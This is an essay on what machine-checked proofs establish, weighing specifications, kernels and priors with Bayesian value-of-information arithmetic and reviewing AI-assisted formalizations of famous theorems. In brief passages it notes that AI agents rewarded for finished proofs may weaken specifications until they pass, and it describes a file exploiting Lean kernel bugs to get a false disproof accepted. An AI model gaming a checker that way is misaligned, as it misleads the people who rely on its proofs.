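# When Formal Verification Adds Information, and How to Choose What to Verify

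## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking every step, that a precisely written statement about a program, a hardware design or a mathematical theorem follows from stated assumptions. People write the statement and its proof in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The proof assistant rejects the proof if any step does not follow from what came before.

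Alan Turing proved a small program correct by hand in the late 1940s, and researchers have wanted machines to do the checking since the 1960s. For most of that time, the work was very laborious. Diminished Capacity's blog essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* reports that the first proof of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took twenty person-years, and the first proof of CompCert, a compiler for the C language, took six. AI systems now write many of the proofs. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes how Anthropic asked him to look at a 13-million-line AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. More people now see the words "checked in Lean" attached to claims they can't judge for themselves, so it matters what those words cover.

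### From the claim to the world

In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), the computer scientist John McCarthy imagined a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It receives requests to land, puts the planes in order, and clears each one only after the plane ahead has landed and left the runway. Passengers want to know that planes land safely. This is the intended claim, but it is in ordinary words, and a computer cannot check it as it stands.

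A proof assistant checks that a formal statement is true of a model, given the assumptions. Somebody has to write the statement, for instance that the program never issues a clearance while its records show a plane on the runway. Somebody also has to supply the model, which describes what the program does in the proof assistant's own logic. People have to use other methods to establish that the statement expresses the original claim, that the model matches the compiled code on the tower's computer, and that the code's records and actions correspond to what happens with the actual radar, radios, pilots and tarmac.

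A formal statement may not capture the whole claim it stands for. The statement about the tower concerns the program's records, while the passengers care about planes. McCarthy proposed separate specifications for what a program outputs and for what happens as a result, borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of language between commanding someone to do something and getting them to do it. To infer the result from the output, one has to assume that the sensors locate planes correctly, that pilots obey, and that no plane nearby is flying outside the system. It is also easy to leave something out of the statement. A cryptographic library can provably compute the right output for every input and still leak its keys, because, as Paul Kocher discovered, an attacker can work out a key from the time or power a device uses. The developers of seL4 warn that formal proofs prove exactly what you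 have stated, which may differ from what you meant.

The step from model to code is weak when someone writes the model by reading the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, explains that when an AI system reads code in one language and writes a model of it in another, the model may drop an error path, and every proof about the model will still go through. A mechanical translation based on a precise definition of the source language is safer. It takes less work to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. Even for a program written in Lean itself, *Type Checking in Lean 4* (ammkrn) explains that a proof covers the program as Lean's logic defines it, so anyone who extends the result to the compiled version is also trusting the compiler.

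The seL4 team has verified this link further than most projects do. On some processors, automatic tools also verify the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the assumptions that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works to specification. The proof therefore no longer applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

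### Specifications, kernels and assumptions

For a program, the formal statement is called the specification. A specification for a sorting program might be that the output is in order and contains exactly the items in the input. Both conditions are needed, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first.

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof. The developers of Lean point out that bugs in the much larger programs that search for proofs do not threaten the result. If a faulty search program produces a supposed proof that 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel rejects it. Kernels have had bugs too, though they are small enough to study closely. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is about 400 lines long and has been proved sound in a stronger version of the same system. According to Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and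 System Assurance*, newcomers tend to worry most about the kernel, but Rushby's long experience puts it a distant third, behind statements that formalize the wrong thing and gaps that the verification never covered.

A proof's assumptions are the statements it uses without proving them. Lean lets a user declare any statement as an axiom, even a false one. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, assumes a falsehood in one line and uses it to prove that 2 = 5 in the next. A reader can catch this quickly because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. But the command does not list the conditions in the theorem's own statement, which can also cause problems.

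A counterexample is a case in which a statement fails. For example, 9 is a counterexample to the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. A vacuous statement has no counterexamples, because nothing can meet its conditions. Tolmach and Klaus repeat an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The testers supplied a deliberately wrong step, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). One system translated this with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement is vacuous, and Lean will accept a proof of the false step.

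### A statement that compiles and is false

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that for any whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard's post contains a short piece of Lean code that looks like this theorem. The code defines the statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. It compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

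Compiling a definition like this shows only that the expression is well formed. The statement can still be false, just as a false sentence can be grammatical. The proof would be a separate piece of code, and no proof of this statement will compile, because zero values are counterexamples. Mathematicians use "theorem" for both the statement and its proof, so it is easy to mistake "it compiles" for "it's true". Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

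This mistake is fairly safe, because anyone who tried to prove the statement would fail and would probably soon notice the zeros. A mistake in the other direction does more damage. If the author had required a to be both positive and less than 1, no natural number would qualify, so the statement would be vacuously true and a very short proof of it would compile.

Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to spot the missing condition in his example. Longer statements are harder to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Lean's standard mathematical library. When the company Axiom announced an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's meaning depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed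 to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence because a garbled definition would often make the theorem false and so unprovable, but it does much less to rule out a definition that makes the theorem too easy.

### Proved, refuted or stuck

An attempt at a proof can end with a proof, a counterexample, or neither. The Lean manual illustrates these outcomes with `decide`, one of Lean's automatic commands. The command proves 2 + 2 ≠ 5, reports that 1 ≠ 1 is false, and stops without a verdict on a proposition that has no further definition.

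A counterexample is usually worth having, although it doesn't show whether the program or its specification is wrong. A stalled proof is harder to interpret. The statement may be true but difficult to prove, or it may be false with no counterexample found yet. The assumptions may also be too weak to settle the matter, in which case more work won't help until someone adds another assumption. In Rushby's distinction between soundness and completeness, a sound prover never proves a false statement, but it may well fail to prove a true one. An outsider therefore can't tell from a stalled proof whether the program is correct.

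Engineers reduce the ambiguity by testing first. They run the program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs (fuzzing) and check the specification against each result. Diminished Capacity recommends this before attempting a proof, since people can waste a lot of time trying to prove something false. A bad response to getting stuck is to weaken the statement until the proof goes through. Tolmach and Klaus point out that rewarding an AI agent for finished proofs gives it a reason to do this.

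### The old dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists argued about the value of program verification long before many programs had been verified. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, held that it was "bound to fail". They observed that mathematicians come to believe a theorem mostly by explaining it to colleagues, who restate it, generalize it and use it in their own work, exposing errors as they do, rather than by checking its logical steps. They thought nobody would do this for the proof of a program, which is long, shallow and dull. They also objected that requirements start out informal, so translating them into a formal specification is itself an informal step, and that checking a program against its specification means little if the programmers have been adjusting each to fit the other.

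The argument about readers has held up worst. Nobody needs to read a proof that a kernel has checked, and McCarthy recalled that people in the field had expected from the start that proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program, and the teams behind seL4 and CompCert have proved them wrong. In a *Letter to the Editor* that same year, Leslie Lamport credited the paper with excellent observations but objected that it left readers to choose between ignoring verification and having a naive faith in it. He conceded that fairly many people did have that naive faith. The objections about specifications have held up much better. Lipton (2019) had mixed feelings about the paper forty years later in *A Polemical Overreach?*, and was still asking who proves that the specification is correct.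 The worry about independence has probably grown, now that one AI system can write the model, the specification and the proof in a single run.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that an algorithm is a logical structure and a proper subject for proof, but that a program is a cause at work in a physical machine, and we learn what physical causes do only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility". In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused Fetzer of inventing an opponent who claimed absolute certainty. Fetzer replied that he had never called verification useless. He objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance,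 a belief he had found in the writings of Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether (*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, 2025). McCarthy came close to that position in 1989, when he described the goal of the field as eliminating the testing of programs on cases. The seL4 developers, however, still test their verified code, including its speed and whether its interface is the one they intended.

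Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, rebuts Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible. Ladkin notes that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that a specification can be logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets that specification, and the proof takes a single step. So verification is possible, but the example also shows that a successful verification can establish very little about a program.

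In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) argued that program verification is applied mathematics, and that all applied mathematics is conditional. A theorem about a model is true of the world if the model fits the world, and there is usually no way to prove mathematically that it does. Engineers still rely on such theorems every day because they have other grounds for trusting their models. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most, but he was much less hopeful about models of users and surroundings. He noted that many faults in released programs come from situations nobody had foreseen.

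That reply seems right, but it leaves open what any particular proof is worth. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and returns some hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He now knows that his program meets its specification, but not how safe or dependable it is, or what it will do outside the limits that the specification covers. He may have been nearly certain of the result beforehand and would have shipped the code anyway, or he may have had real doubts, so that a failed proof would have stopped him. When should a proof change what a reasonable person believes or does?

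## How to measure what a proof tells you

Suppose an engineer is about to attempt a proof of a formal statement S, and her prior probability that S is true is p. Let t be the probability that the attempt ends in an accepted proof if S is true, and f the probability that it does if S is false, which could happen if the kernel has a bug.

A pass can come about in two ways. Either S is true and the proof succeeds, which has probability pt, or S is false and the proof assistant accepts a bad proof, which has probability (1 − p)f. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability of S after a pass is the share of all passes that are genuine:

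P(S | pass) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.001, a pass raises the probability of S from 0.5 to about 0.999. In general, a pass multiplies the odds of S by t/f, which is 800 here, so f matters only relative to t. For a famous open problem, t may be tiny, and then a pass can be weak evidence for S even if f is very small.

According to the Collatz conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains that the file exploited a missing check in the kernel. Imagine a mathematician who gave the conjecture a 1% chance of being false, thought an attempt like this had a 1% chance of finding a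 real disproof if there was one, and expected one bad disproof in 10,000 to get through. Lean's acceptance should have raised her probability that the conjecture was false to about 50%. She would have had good reason to look for a bug before telling anyone about the result.

Running a second checker should help a great deal against accidental errors. If two checkers each accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, both will accept the same bad proof only once in a million. Multiplying error rates this way makes much less sense when a capable system is searching for anything the checkers will accept. The Collatz file also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language, in a version that was a week out of date. The two checkers had different bugs, and the file exploited both.

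Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. By October, Lean came with four extra checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts nothing contradictory, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The compiler that builds con-leche could still have bugs, so the developers also translated con-leche into a second language with a different compiler. Breitner, who created con-leche with the help of AI, had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). When several up-to-date checkers accept a proof, f is now probably small enough to ignore for most purposes.

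A stalled attempt can also change the probability that a statement is true, depending on how often the engineer proves true statements and refutes false ones. Suppose p is 0.9 and she proves half of true statements. If she also refutes half of false ones, a stall leaves the probability at 0.9. If her testing refutes nine in ten false statements, a stall raises it to about 0.98, because she would probably have refuted a false statement. But if she proves 95% of true statements and refutes only half of false ones, a stall lowers it to 0.47.

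### Surprise in bits

Information theory measures the surprise of an outcome as log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability someone gave it beforehand. An outcome with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, one with a probability of a quarter carries 2, and a certain outcome carries none. The average surprise of the possible answers, each weighted by its probability, is the entropy of the question. For an error-free check, which passes every true statement and fails every false one, the entropy is

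H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

At p = 0.5, the check yields 1 bit whether it passes or fails. At p = 0.99, a pass yields 0.014 bits and a failure 6.6 bits. Since failures are rare, the average is only 0.08 bits. Most of the expected information from checking a nearly certain statement comes from the small chance that the check fails, so you learn very little when it passes.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has a prior based on real forecasts. In *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 63 forecasters put the chance at 92%, assuming the hypothesis was settled by 2100. Given that prior, the proof Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 provided 0.12 bits of information about whether the hypothesis is true, while a disproof would have provided 3.6 bits.

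People were still astonished by how early the proof came. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. A forecaster who had given a 1% chance to a proof that month gained 6.6 bits of information about the pace of AI, though she learned almost nothing new about prime numbers.

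Lean's check also tested whether Alpöge's 17 million lines of code were a proof at all. A reader could be 92% sure of the hypothesis and still seriously doubt the file. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within about a day dozens of people had compiled the code and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. Several checkers then accepted the proof. For a reader who had given the file an even chance of being sound, these results provided about 1 bit of information, eight times as much as the news that the hypothesis was true.

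### What an answer is worth

The number of bits a proof provides depends only on probabilities, so a proof about a toy program can provide as many as a proof about a pacemaker. To account for the stakes, suppose someone must decide whether to release a program. Releasing it brings a gain G if S is true and a loss L if S is false, while holding it back brings neither.

Without a check, releasing is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. She should therefore release the program if p is above L/(G + L), and otherwise hold it back. With a perfect check she releases it only when S is true, which is worth pG on average. The value of information is the improvement that the check makes to her average result. If she would otherwise have held the program back, she gains the whole of pG. If she would have released it anyway, she gains (1 − p)L, the average loss that the check prevents. In both cases the value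 comes to the smaller of the two amounts:

value of a perfect check = min(pG, (1 − p)L)

As p rises, pG grows and (1 − p)L shrinks, so the value is highest where the two are equal, at p = L/(G + L). There she is indifferent between releasing and holding back. This p is one half only when G equals L. In the table, G is 1 and L is either 1 or 50.

| Prior p | Average bits | Value if L = 1 | Value if L = 50 |
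|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

With L = 50, the statement most worth checking is one that is already 98% certain. A 2% chance of losing 50 is enough to make her hold the program back, and a perfect check would let her release it nearly every time. With equal stakes, the same check is worth a fiftieth as much. This is the best argument for proving things that experts already believe. At 99.9%, however, the check is worth only 0.05, and someone who wants to justify a proof has to argue either that the loss would be far greater or that the experts are overconfident.

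Real checks are worth less than perfect ones because some attempts to prove true statements fail. With p = 0.99 and L = 50 as before, but t = 0.8 and f = 0.001, she releases the program if the proof passes. If it doesn't, the probability of S falls to 0.95, below the 0.98 she needs, so she doesn't release the program, even though it is usually fine. The value of the check drops from 0.50 to 0.30.

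At p = 0.999, the same check is worth nothing. A failed attempt would lower the probability to 0.995, which is still high enough for her to release the program. The check still carries information in bits, but no result would change her decision. Similarly, if a company has announced a launch date and would keep to it even if the proof stalled, the verification is worth nothing to that decision, though it may be worth something to customers who are still deciding whether to buy.

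These values, given by min(pG, (1 − p)L), leave out the work needed to produce a proof, which has fallen quickly. Formalizing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years, whereas Anthropic's system produced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). With less work required, many more proofs are worth having, including proofs of fairly safe statements. But being easier to produce doesn't make a proof more useful if it could not have changed anyone's decision, so the number of verified statements is a poor measure of how much anyone has learned.

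### Carrying the result to the intended claim

People usually decide on the strength of the intended claim, C, and care about S only because it bears on C. The probability of C splits according to whether S is true:

P(C) = P(C | S)P(S) + P(C | not S)P(not S)

Consider a library that reads image files. The intended claim is that a malicious image can't take over the computer, and the formal statement is that the library never writes outside the memory set aside for it. Suppose the statement is 60% likely to be true, and the claim is 98% likely if the statement is true and certainly false otherwise. Before the proof, the probability of the claim is 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588. Afterwards, if f is negligible, it is 0.98.

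For a billing program, the intended claim might be that it charges every customer the right amount, while the formal statement is only that it never crashes. Suppose the formal statement is 90% likely to be true, any crash would make some customer's bill wrong, and a program that never crashes has a 50% chance of charging correctly. The proof then raises the probability of the intended claim from 45% to 50%. The theorem may be as hard to prove as the one about the image library, and the kernel may have checked its proof just as thoroughly.

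Subtracting the earlier probability from the later one gives the improvement in general:

gain in P(C) = P(not S) × [P(C | S) − P(C | not S)]

The gain is the doubt about the statement multiplied by how much the claim depends on it. The gain is 0.4 × 0.98, or about 0.39, for the image library and 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, for the billing program. If either factor is close to zero, the proof adds almost no support for the claim.

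*What Use is Verified Software?* (Rushby, 2007) gives two reasons why a system's safety may depend only weakly on a verified property. A system built on correct programs can fail because engineers proved inadequate properties, so P(C | S) may be well below 1. A satisfactory system can also contain incorrect programs, because the rest of the system keeps them out of situations where they go wrong or handles the results. P(C | not S) may then be high, and the proof removes a danger that the rest of the system already controlled.

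With G = 1 and L = 10, releasing a program now makes sense only if C is more than 91% likely. The proof puts the image library above that threshold, but the billing program stays far below it whether its proof succeeds or fails. With L = 50, the threshold is just over 98%, and even the image library would need more evidence, such as a long run of fuzzing.

Weak properties are still worth checking. Rushby argues that a violation of one can warn of other problems. Formal verification considers every possible execution, so it can find a crash in a situation that neither the developers nor the testers thought of, which suggests that other things may go wrong in that situation too. Automatic analysis has found bugs in aircraft software that had already been through the testing required for the highest level of certification. Finding such a bug should also lower confidence in the tests that missed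 it. Rushby is much less sure what to make of a successful proof of a weak property, and the billing program shows why.

The formula also assumes that the proof changes only the probability of S, but in practice a proof can change P(C | S) as well. A team may correct its specification several times before the proof goes through, which gives it better reasons to think the specification faithful. Evidence can also weaken those reasons. Rushby describes Littlewood and Wright's analysis of a case that combines a proof with testing. Both depend on the specification, because the testers use it to decide which results count as failures. If harder and harder tests turn up no failures, the most reasonable conclusion may be that the testers can't recognize failures. Littlewood and Wright found that this oddity disappears when the proof supports an unqualified claim that the program is perfect, though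 Rushby points out that they assumed the proof covered the whole specification.

### Can a theorem have a probability?

All of these formulas face a logical objection. The code and the definitions determine whether a program meets its specification, just as the definition of π determines its digits. Nothing about the answer is left to chance, so a probability of 0.9 seems out of place.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the claim φ that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ" is also true. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly rational reasoner would be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, without computing any digits of π. If φ is false, the same argument makes its negation certain. So p is always 0 or 1, the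 entropy and min(pG, (1 − p)L) are both zero, and such a reasoner never learns anything from a proof.

People obviously learn from proofs, so the mistake must be in assuming that a reasoner has already worked out every consequence of what she knows. I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a more lenient rule, under which an implication constrains someone's probabilities only once she has established it. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Schwarz gives examples of behaviour that any theory has to explain, such as a customer who complains that the cashier gave him the wrong change when he has miscounted, or a chess player who makes a stupid move. An engineer who pays for a test whose result she could in principle have worked out in her head is another example. She is acting on a probability between 0 and 1, which is all that is required for calculating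 the value of information.

Hacking's rule doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues set them using an imaginary stock market, which runs while a slow process keeps producing proofs. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as the statement's probability. Roughly, they require that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They give an algorithm that meets this requirement. If nobody has an efficient way to predict distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. It also learns many patterns among true statements long before the proofs arrive.

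Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time, and its good behaviour is guaranteed only in the long run, so no engineer will use it to set a prior. But it answers the objection by showing that someone can hold sensible intermediate probabilities about mathematical facts. A more practical idea, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace back to the statistician Leonard Savage, is to judge a statement by how often similar statements have been true, if you know nothing that bears directly on it. An engineer might start from the share of comparable programs in which verification found a fault.

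The paper also separates uncertainty about logical facts, which harder thinking can reduce, from uncertainty about the world, which takes observation to reduce. For the control tower program, the uncertainty about S is logical. Much of the remaining uncertainty in P(C | S) is about radar, radios and pilots, and no proof assistant can remove it.

### Whose doubt counts

The prior also varies from person to person. Suppose a developer has tested her program for years and is 99.9% sure that it meets its specification, while a customer who has read only the brochure is 90% sure. With G = 1 and L = 50, a perfect check is worth 0.05 to the developer and 0.90 to the customer. The surprise of a successful result is about a hundred times as large for the customer as for the developer. These differences are appropriate because the two start with different evidence. The statement "this proof was informative"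 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and about what.

Another problem is that the customer probably can't read the proof. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises this problem in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), written after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He prefers a standard by which he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He grants that Lean mechanizes the role of the skeptic, who refuses to believe a claim unless the argument compels it, but he doesn't think a certificate can replace a human in that role.

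Friedman is right that most people who accept a machine-checked proof are trusting somebody. For them, f has to cover the people as well as the kernel, because someone may have misreported the result, run an outdated checker, or proved a different statement. But this authority is unusually trustworthy because strangers can repeat the check. After Alpöge's announcement, doubters didn't have to take his word for it, since dozens of people had compiled the same code and produced the same exported proof, and anyone with a large enough computer could do the same.

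DeMillo and Lipton (2026), who co-wrote the 1979 attack on program verification, go further than Friedman. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they still hold that belief in a theorem depends on human readers. The Riemann proof is a strong counterexample, because the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it the day after its release, when nobody could have read its 17 million lines.

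The two authors have a stronger point when they complain that OpenAI has separated solving problems from understanding them. This section's formulas measure only how much a proof should change someone's belief that a statement is true, and what that change is worth to someone with a decision to make. They don't count understanding. Mathematicians were already fairly sure of the Riemann hypothesis, and many wanted a proof mainly to learn why it is true, which a proof that no one can follow does little to explain.

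The value of a proof depends on how doubtful the claim was beforehand, so anyone selling verification has a reason to exaggerate that doubt. People also easily misremember their own doubts after a success. The remedy is to have people write down their probabilities before the attempt starts, preferably including some who gain nothing from the result. The Metaculus forecast is useful because it was recorded before anyone had a proof to promote.

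### Severe tests

Some philosophers prefer to judge evidence without a prior. Karl Popper held that a theory gains support only by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Deborah Mayo, a critic of Bayesian statistics, developed this into a general account of evidence, in which a claim passes a severe test only if the test would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. On this view, we should look at the chance of a pass when the intended claim is false.

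We can work out that chance for the two programs above if we assume that the check of S itself is perfect. Among image libraries that a malicious file could take over, only about 3% would pass, so the proof is a severe test of the claim. Among billing programs that charge somebody the wrong amount, 82% would pass, because most of them go wrong without ever crashing. A kernel that never makes a mistake would not lower that percentage. If the specification is equivalent to "true", every faulty program passes.

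Severity fits the Bayesian formulas better than the dispute between the two schools might suggest. Rushby reports the philosopher Branden Fitelson's argument that the best measures of the strength of evidence compare the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true with its probability if the hypothesis is false. A pass multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities. The ratio is about 34 for the image library and 1.2 for the billing program, and the developer and her customer can agree on it even if they began with very different priors. But a severe test can still be a waste of effort. No kernel worth using would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, so proving that 2 + 2 ≠ 5 is about as severe as a test can be, yet nobody learns anything from it. To decide whether a proof is worth having, one also needs to know how much the claim was in doubt and what depended on it.

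Mayo's approach is most useful as a reminder to look at how people arrived at the evidence. Suppose a team weakens its specification until a proof goes through, then publishes only the final version. Every step of the published proof is valid, and the chance that the kernel accepted a false statement may be close to zero. But the team would have ended up with some accepted proof whether or not its program was safe, so getting a proof accepted hardly tests safety. A reader can't detect this from the final theorem alone. She would also need the earlier versions of the specification and the reasons for each change.

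## Errors found by formalizing mathematics

When mathematicians formalize a published proof, they test both whether the theorem is true and whether the published argument proves it. If the argument is faulty, they may still be able to prove the theorem by repairing the argument or finding another. Experts are usually close to certain that a famous theorem is true, but few of them are as confident that every page of a long proof is correct.

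The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages. If each page independently had one chance in a thousand of containing a serious mistake, the chance that the whole proof contained none would be about three in ten million. So hearing only that formalization found a mistake in a proof of that length gives us almost no information. It is more useful to know how serious the mistakes were and whether the theorem still held.

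### Two proofs that experts could not finish checking

In 1998 Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no stack of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. The proof combined a few hundred pages of text with a very large computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. They could not certify the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

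By then Hales had started a project to produce a formal proof, which ran from 2003 to 2014. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the result at about 500,000 lines of code. During the project, Hales and his colleagues published a list of errata for the original proof, but none of the mistakes invalidated the theorem. They also reorganized the argument before formalizing it, so the proof that the computer checked is not quite the one that the referees read. If we take the referees' 99% as the prior for the theorem, the successful formalization provided only 0.014 bits of information about whether it was true. It mainly contributed by checking the calculations, which the referees had been unable to verify.

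In December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to check a recent theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved in condensed mathematics, their attempt to rebuild the foundations for combining algebra with analysis. He wrote that he had been obsessed with the proof for much of 2019 and still had small doubts. Study groups around the world were reading the theory, but as far as he knew, none had worked through this proof. He expected people to use the theorem without checking its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. The theory's prospects in real analysis depended on the theorem, and he wrote that being 99.9% sure was not enough.

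That is consistent with the formula for the value of a perfect check, even though it sounds extravagant. When a theorem has a 99.9% prior probability of being true, a check is worth most if relying on the theorem would do 999 times as much harm if it were false as it would do good if it were true. Someone who expects a whole field to build on the theorem could reasonably think the ratio was about that large.

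The volunteers checked the part that worried Scholze most within about six months and finished the whole theorem in 2022. The project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, came to about 90,000 lines and involved about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists. They found the usual small imprecisions, one of which worried Scholze for a day. The proof measured the size of certain objects by taking the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers, but did not allow for the fact that the set may not contain that bound. Allowing a little slack in the estimates repaired the argument. The project confirmed Scholze's strong suspicion that the theorem was true. It also showed that his written proof, which he had doubted more, had been very nearly right.

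### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem has a long history of wrong proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a German prize announced in 1908 drew 621 of them in its first year. Andrew Wiles's first attempt, presented in June 1993, was also wrong. Two months into the checking, a human reviewer asked him a question that exposed a critical gap, the most consequential mistake in the history of the modern proof. Wiles spent a year closing it, partly with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

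When Buzzard's team began to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, few number theorists doubted the repaired proof, which was almost thirty years old. Later that year Antoine Chambert-Loir, who was translating some of the background theory into Lean, found a mistake in a 1960s proof about divided powers. Divided powers let algebraists handle expressions like xⁿ/n! in settings where they can't divide by n!, and mathematicians had built a large theory, crystalline cohomology, on them. Wheeler (2024), in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*, told users of another proof system, Metamath, about the error and remarked that people in formalization had long argued that it exposes such errors.

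Experts repaired the proof quickly. A failure to repair it would have been very surprising, since mathematicians had used crystalline cohomology for decades without meeting a contradiction. The discovery is good evidence that a faulty proof can remain in a heavily used part of the literature for sixty years, but it gave no one a reason to doubt Fermat's Last Theorem.

Anthropic's agents then formalized the whole theorem in August 2026, and the company published the proof in September. Its announcement reports no error in the literature, but the agents did catch mistakes in their own work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says they usually checked that a statement was true before attempting a proof, which eliminated several false statements early.

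Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared selected parts of the Lean code with the papers they are based on. One AI agent listed the differences, and a second checked the list against both the papers and the code. Some of the Lean results cover only Frey curves, the special curves that a counterexample to Fermat would produce. Others use different definitions from the papers. None of the differences Asher investigated established a mistake in the literature.

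### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists the pieces from which all finite groups are built. Daniel Gorenstein, who oversaw the work, declared it complete in February 1981, but Elwes (2006) recalls in *An enormous theorem* that many mathematicians were sceptical. Their doubts were justified, because one case remained open for more than two decades, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in a two-volume work. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later repaired another omission. Ordinary scholarship had therefore found two gaps before anyone formalized the proof, and the theorem had survived both.

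Axiom's AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote their formal proof in 24 days, and the company released it in October 2026. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems the work exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as typographical errors, errors in tables and missing conditions, but that 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record needed attention. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result used to show that the list of finite simple groups is complete.

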